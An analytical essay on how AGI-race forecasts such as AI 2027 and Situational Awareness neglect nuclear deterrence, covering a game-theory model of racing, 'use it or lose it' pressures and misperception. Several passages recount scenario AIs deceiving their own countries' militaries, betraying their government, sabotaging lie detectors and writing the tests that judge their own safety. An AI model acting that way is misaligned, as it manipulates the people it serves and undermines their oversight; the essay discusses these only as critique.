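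They conclude that if AGI leaves deterrence intact, the winner of the AI race will not rule the world, but it might win proxy wars almost at will. If the United States lost the race, it probably couldn't threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea, but it could still protect its own territory.

If AGI does threaten deterrence, they expect grave danger whoever wins, because nuclear states will take desperate steps to keep their ability to retaliate. A country might let more people order a launch, in case drones killed its president. It might build a system that fires automatically unless it keeps receiving a coded signal to hold. A weak state could hide a stockpile in a remote place and threaten to detonate it there. Enough explosions might cause a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks sunlight and ruins harvests worldwide, and no missile defence could prevent that.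 Carrying out the threat would also starve the country that made it, so rivals might not believe it. Each of these steps makes an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely.

This frame is better than the one most of the scenarios use, because both branches give reasons to doubt that winning the race settles everything. Its weakness is that governments may not know which branch they are on. Washington could believe that deterrence still holds while Beijing believes it is about to fail, and Beijing would then take the desperate steps even if Washington was right. Countries could also be on different branches, with Britain on one and Russia on the other.

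### A model that assumes retaliation away

The same gap appears in formal work. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, models the AGI race as a game in which two countries each decide whether to deploy AGI now or wait. Its main result is that in some cases, which Tan calls the "suicide region", both countries race even though each expects to lose by it.

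The result comes from comparing two payoffs. Let V be the value of the prize, I the cost of deploying, and π the chance that the AGI does what its owner wants. If it doesn't, the result is a worldwide disaster that costs each country D. When the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- Country that deploys first: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Country that waits: −(1 − π)D

The expected harm from the disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same on both lines, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Going first is better than waiting whenever V is greater than I/π, however bad the disaster would be. But deploying is worthwhile in itself only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

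Suppose that π is 50%, I is 1 and D is 100. The countries start racing once the prize is worth more than 2, although they don't gain from deploying until it is worth more than 102. If the disaster were ten times worse, they wouldn't gain from deploying until the prize was worth more than 1,002, but they would still start racing at 2, because the disaster would hit everyone equally.

Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the prospect of more damage does discourage an attack because a country that waits survives. In the AGI race, he writes, "there is no credible threat of a second strike", because the winner will dominate the loser completely. Goldstein and Salib say this claim needs checking. In his limitations section, Tan discusses the number of players, the speed of safety research and unequal disaster costs, but not the assumption that the loser's missiles would no longer deter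 the winner.

Restoring them changes the result in two ways. First, a loser that can still retaliate keeps its government and its territory, so coming second is less terrible. Tan's equations already allow the loser to keep a share of the prize, though he uses this to study agreements on dividing AI's profits. With the numbers above, the effect is large:

| Share of the prize the loser keeps | Prize value at which countries start to race |
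|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 50% | No prize is big enough |

Second, retaliation can harm the winner alone. If a country whose AGI works faces a 10% chance of losing 100 to retaliation, the point at which it starts to race rises from 2 to 12. This works only if the loser has little left to lose. If a nuclear war would ruin both countries equally, the harm cancels out of the comparison, just as the AI disaster does.

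Nuclear weapons could shrink the suicide region considerably, mostly by making defeat survivable, but they don't eliminate it. A surviving arsenal also wouldn't restrain every kind of race, since few governments would fire missiles in response to a rival turning on an advanced AI system.

Tan's model also leaves out the option to attack, since a country can only deploy or wait. Tan finds that good monitoring calms the race at first but destabilises it near the end, when a country that sees its rival about to win might release an unsafe AGI in self-defence. A nuclear power in that position would have other options, including attack.

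### The dangerous interval

When a nuclear power concludes that it is going to lose its deterrent, it enters a dangerous period that lasts until the deterrent is gone or the country finds a way to protect it. During this period, the country can still destroy its rival's cities but expects that it soon won't be able to. Strategists call the resulting pressure to strike "use it or lose it". Friedman applies the phrase to the exposed data centres in *AI 2040*, but it fits missiles at least as well.

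Aschenbrenner's footnote about attacks on computing clusters comes close to describing such an interval, but it doesn't mention the rival's nuclear weapons. He also expects new weapons and defences to upset deterrence "rapidly and repeatedly". This suggests many such intervals, since each new sensor or interceptor could open another, and his proposed deal would have to keep China calm through all of them.

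In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, at least seven months pass between December 2027, when China considers war, and July 2028, when it accepts the treaty. No scene shows Chinese officials discussing their own missiles, though that would have been the natural place to explain why China doesn't launch them.

The interval could also be much longer. In a paper on AI and international security, OpenAI imagines that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster. By 2040, the field would have made a century of progress at today's rate. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one first went to sea, the science of detecting it would be fifty years ahead of where people now expect it to be when that submarine retires. The submarine might stay safe for years after that, because the science would still have to be turned into working equipment.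 But the United States would see the problem coming a decade ahead and be unable to design a replacement in time.

In the Perry World House collection, Kreps argues that faster AGI development would be safer because it would shorten the period of uncertainty. That is true only if the monthly risk of war doesn't rise as fast as the period shrinks. A longer period gives diplomats more time, but it also gives generals more chances to blunder. In a hypothetical case, a 2% chance of war each year for ten years comes to about 18% in total. A 2% chance each month for only eight months would be nearly as dangerous, at about 15%.

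### When the fear is mistaken

A government that believes it is about to lose its deterrent has the same reasons to attack whether or not it is right, so the danger doesn't depend on whether superintelligence can really find submarines.

Mistakes are likely because nobody can see a rival's AI clearly. After the first Soviet nuclear test, in 1949, American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive dust on paper filters, but some senior American officials still refused to believe that the US nuclear monopoly was over. The Modern War Institute essay recalls this episode and argues that nothing like those filters will detect the first superintelligence. Governments may take a long time to agree that it exists.

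AI could also make nuclear forces harder to judge. According to the essay, it might insert fake images into a rival's satellite feed, imitate officials in the chain of command, or steer underwater drones that behave like missile submarines. Any lead in finding or hiding weapons might then be brief, and neither rival could be sure which side had it.

According to the essay, this uncertainty could encourage arms races and aggressive spying, but it could also make a first strike less tempting, since the attacker wouldn't trust its own information. Both effects could happen in the same crisis. An attacker that doubts its sensors holds back, while a defender that doubts its submarines sends more of them to sea and puts its missiles on alert. The attacker may then mistake those precautions for preparations to fire.

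Among the omissions, *AI 2027* partly addresses only misperception. In its race ending, Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart deliberately frighten their own countries' armed forces with stories about the other side.

In the slowdown ending, the White House knows that China's AI has betrayed China. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and his co-authors ask whether American officials could prove this by taking a lie-detector test. They conclude that China wouldn't trust an American lie detector, and that its own AI might have sabotaged the Chinese ones. The United States would have the same problem reassuring China about nuclear weapons. Even if it had no way to find Chinese submarines, it could hardly prove this without revealing what its sensors can do, and China would suspect it of hiding the best ones.

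The scenarios themselves could cause the fear. The Modern War Institute essay advises American officials to tone down their talk of AI wonder weapons, because such talk could worsen the rivalry with Russia and China. *Against Aschenbrenner* raises the same concern about Aschenbrenner's writing. A president who repeated an essay's claims might change Chinese nuclear policy, though the essay alone probably wouldn't.

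### Able to attack, but not sure enough to try

Aschenbrenner assumes that being able to disarm a rival means having dominance over it. But someone would still have to give the order, and would want to know how many "significant casualties" means. If it meant one city, some advisers might call the plan a success, but most presidents would probably refuse.

To be 95% sure that a system works at least 99% of the time, engineers need about 300 tests in a row without a failure. The US Navy could test a tracking drone that many times against its own submarines, though these don't sound or behave like Chinese ones. But nobody can realistically test the whole strike, even once.

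A superintelligent adviser could offer an estimate instead, but the president would have to trust the adviser. Even in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, the better outcome, AIs have written most of the tests that OpenBrain uses to judge whether Safer-4, its first superintelligence in that ending, is safe. The human researchers know they won't discover a mistake until it is too late. An estimate from Safer-4 that a strike was almost certain to work would be only as reliable as those tests.

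This gap helps the weaker country. Its deterrent could keep working for years after it had technically failed, because nobody on the other side was sure enough to act. But the weaker country can't count on that, since it doesn't know how cautious the next president will be, so it may behave as if the attack were coming. The other side's doubt could also keep the weaker country in the dangerous interval.

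### How good is the scenario writers' defence?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have a reasonable answer to some of these complaints. A story can follow only one path at a time, and they don't claim to know that theirs is the right one. They write in the preface that "much of this is guesswork", and they scrapped and restarted the scenario many times. In an appendix, they compare forecasting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting a much better chess player's moves.

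They chose to be specific anyway. They explain that if they had written only that a very intelligent system would find some way to win, "much of the value of our project would be lost". Writing the scenario and running tabletop exercises forced them to settle questions that abstract discussions skip. They invite anyone who disagrees to write a new branch from the point where the story goes wrong.

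Specific estimates are easier to check than the claim in *Situational Awareness* that a war would be "no contest". If the job might take a few thousand undersea drones, a reader can work out how much ocean they would cover. The AI Futures Project similarly defends *AI 2040* as an attempt to work things out step by step rather than rely on abstractions. A commenter on its announcement praised the plan for laying out the whole chain of events, but objected that no version of the story has the US government simply take over the AI companies. The commenter suggested that the writers could at least list their political assumptions.

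Forecasters could list their nuclear assumptions too, and lack of space is a poor excuse for leaving them out. *AI 2027* devotes an appendix to how China steals one of OpenBrain's models, but only one bullet point to hunting down a nuclear power's submarines. The appendix specifies that the thieves copy the file in 25 pieces from 25 servers, and that the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. The imbalance is understandable, since the authors know far more about data centres than about submarines and the plot depends on the theft, but a forecast that reaches the brink of nuclear war should state its nuclear assumptions as well.

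The defence is stronger for some of the three omissions than for others, and it doesn't excuse the treatment of the dangerous interval. The authors were free to choose a path on which China doesn't attack, and that may even be the most likely one. But their own story has China considering war and hinting at nuclear war, so they should have explained why it holds back for those seven months, which would have taken only a paragraph from the Chinese side.

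The defence of how the scenario handles misperception is fairly good. The race ending shows one way false fears could spread, and nobody can expect a single story to include every way. The slowdown ending is weaker because each side seems to understand the military balance well enough, even while it is wrong about the AIs.

The defence works best for the gap between being able to carry out a disarming strike and being confident enough to order one. Since nobody in *AI 2027* attempts such a strike, the scenario doesn't have to show that a president would dare to order it. *AI 2027* treats persuasion the same way, making the plot depend on ordinary lobbying rather than on an AI that can talk anyone into anything. Leaving out the most doubtful step makes a story more believable. The exception is Safer-3's advice that the United States could eventually "crush" China by force, which does need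 a strike that somebody would be willing to order.

Aschenbrenner can't use this defence, because he wasn't telling one story among many. He wrote that a couple of years' lead "would mean complete dominance". For that to be true against a nuclear power, nearly every row of the table has to turn out in his favour.
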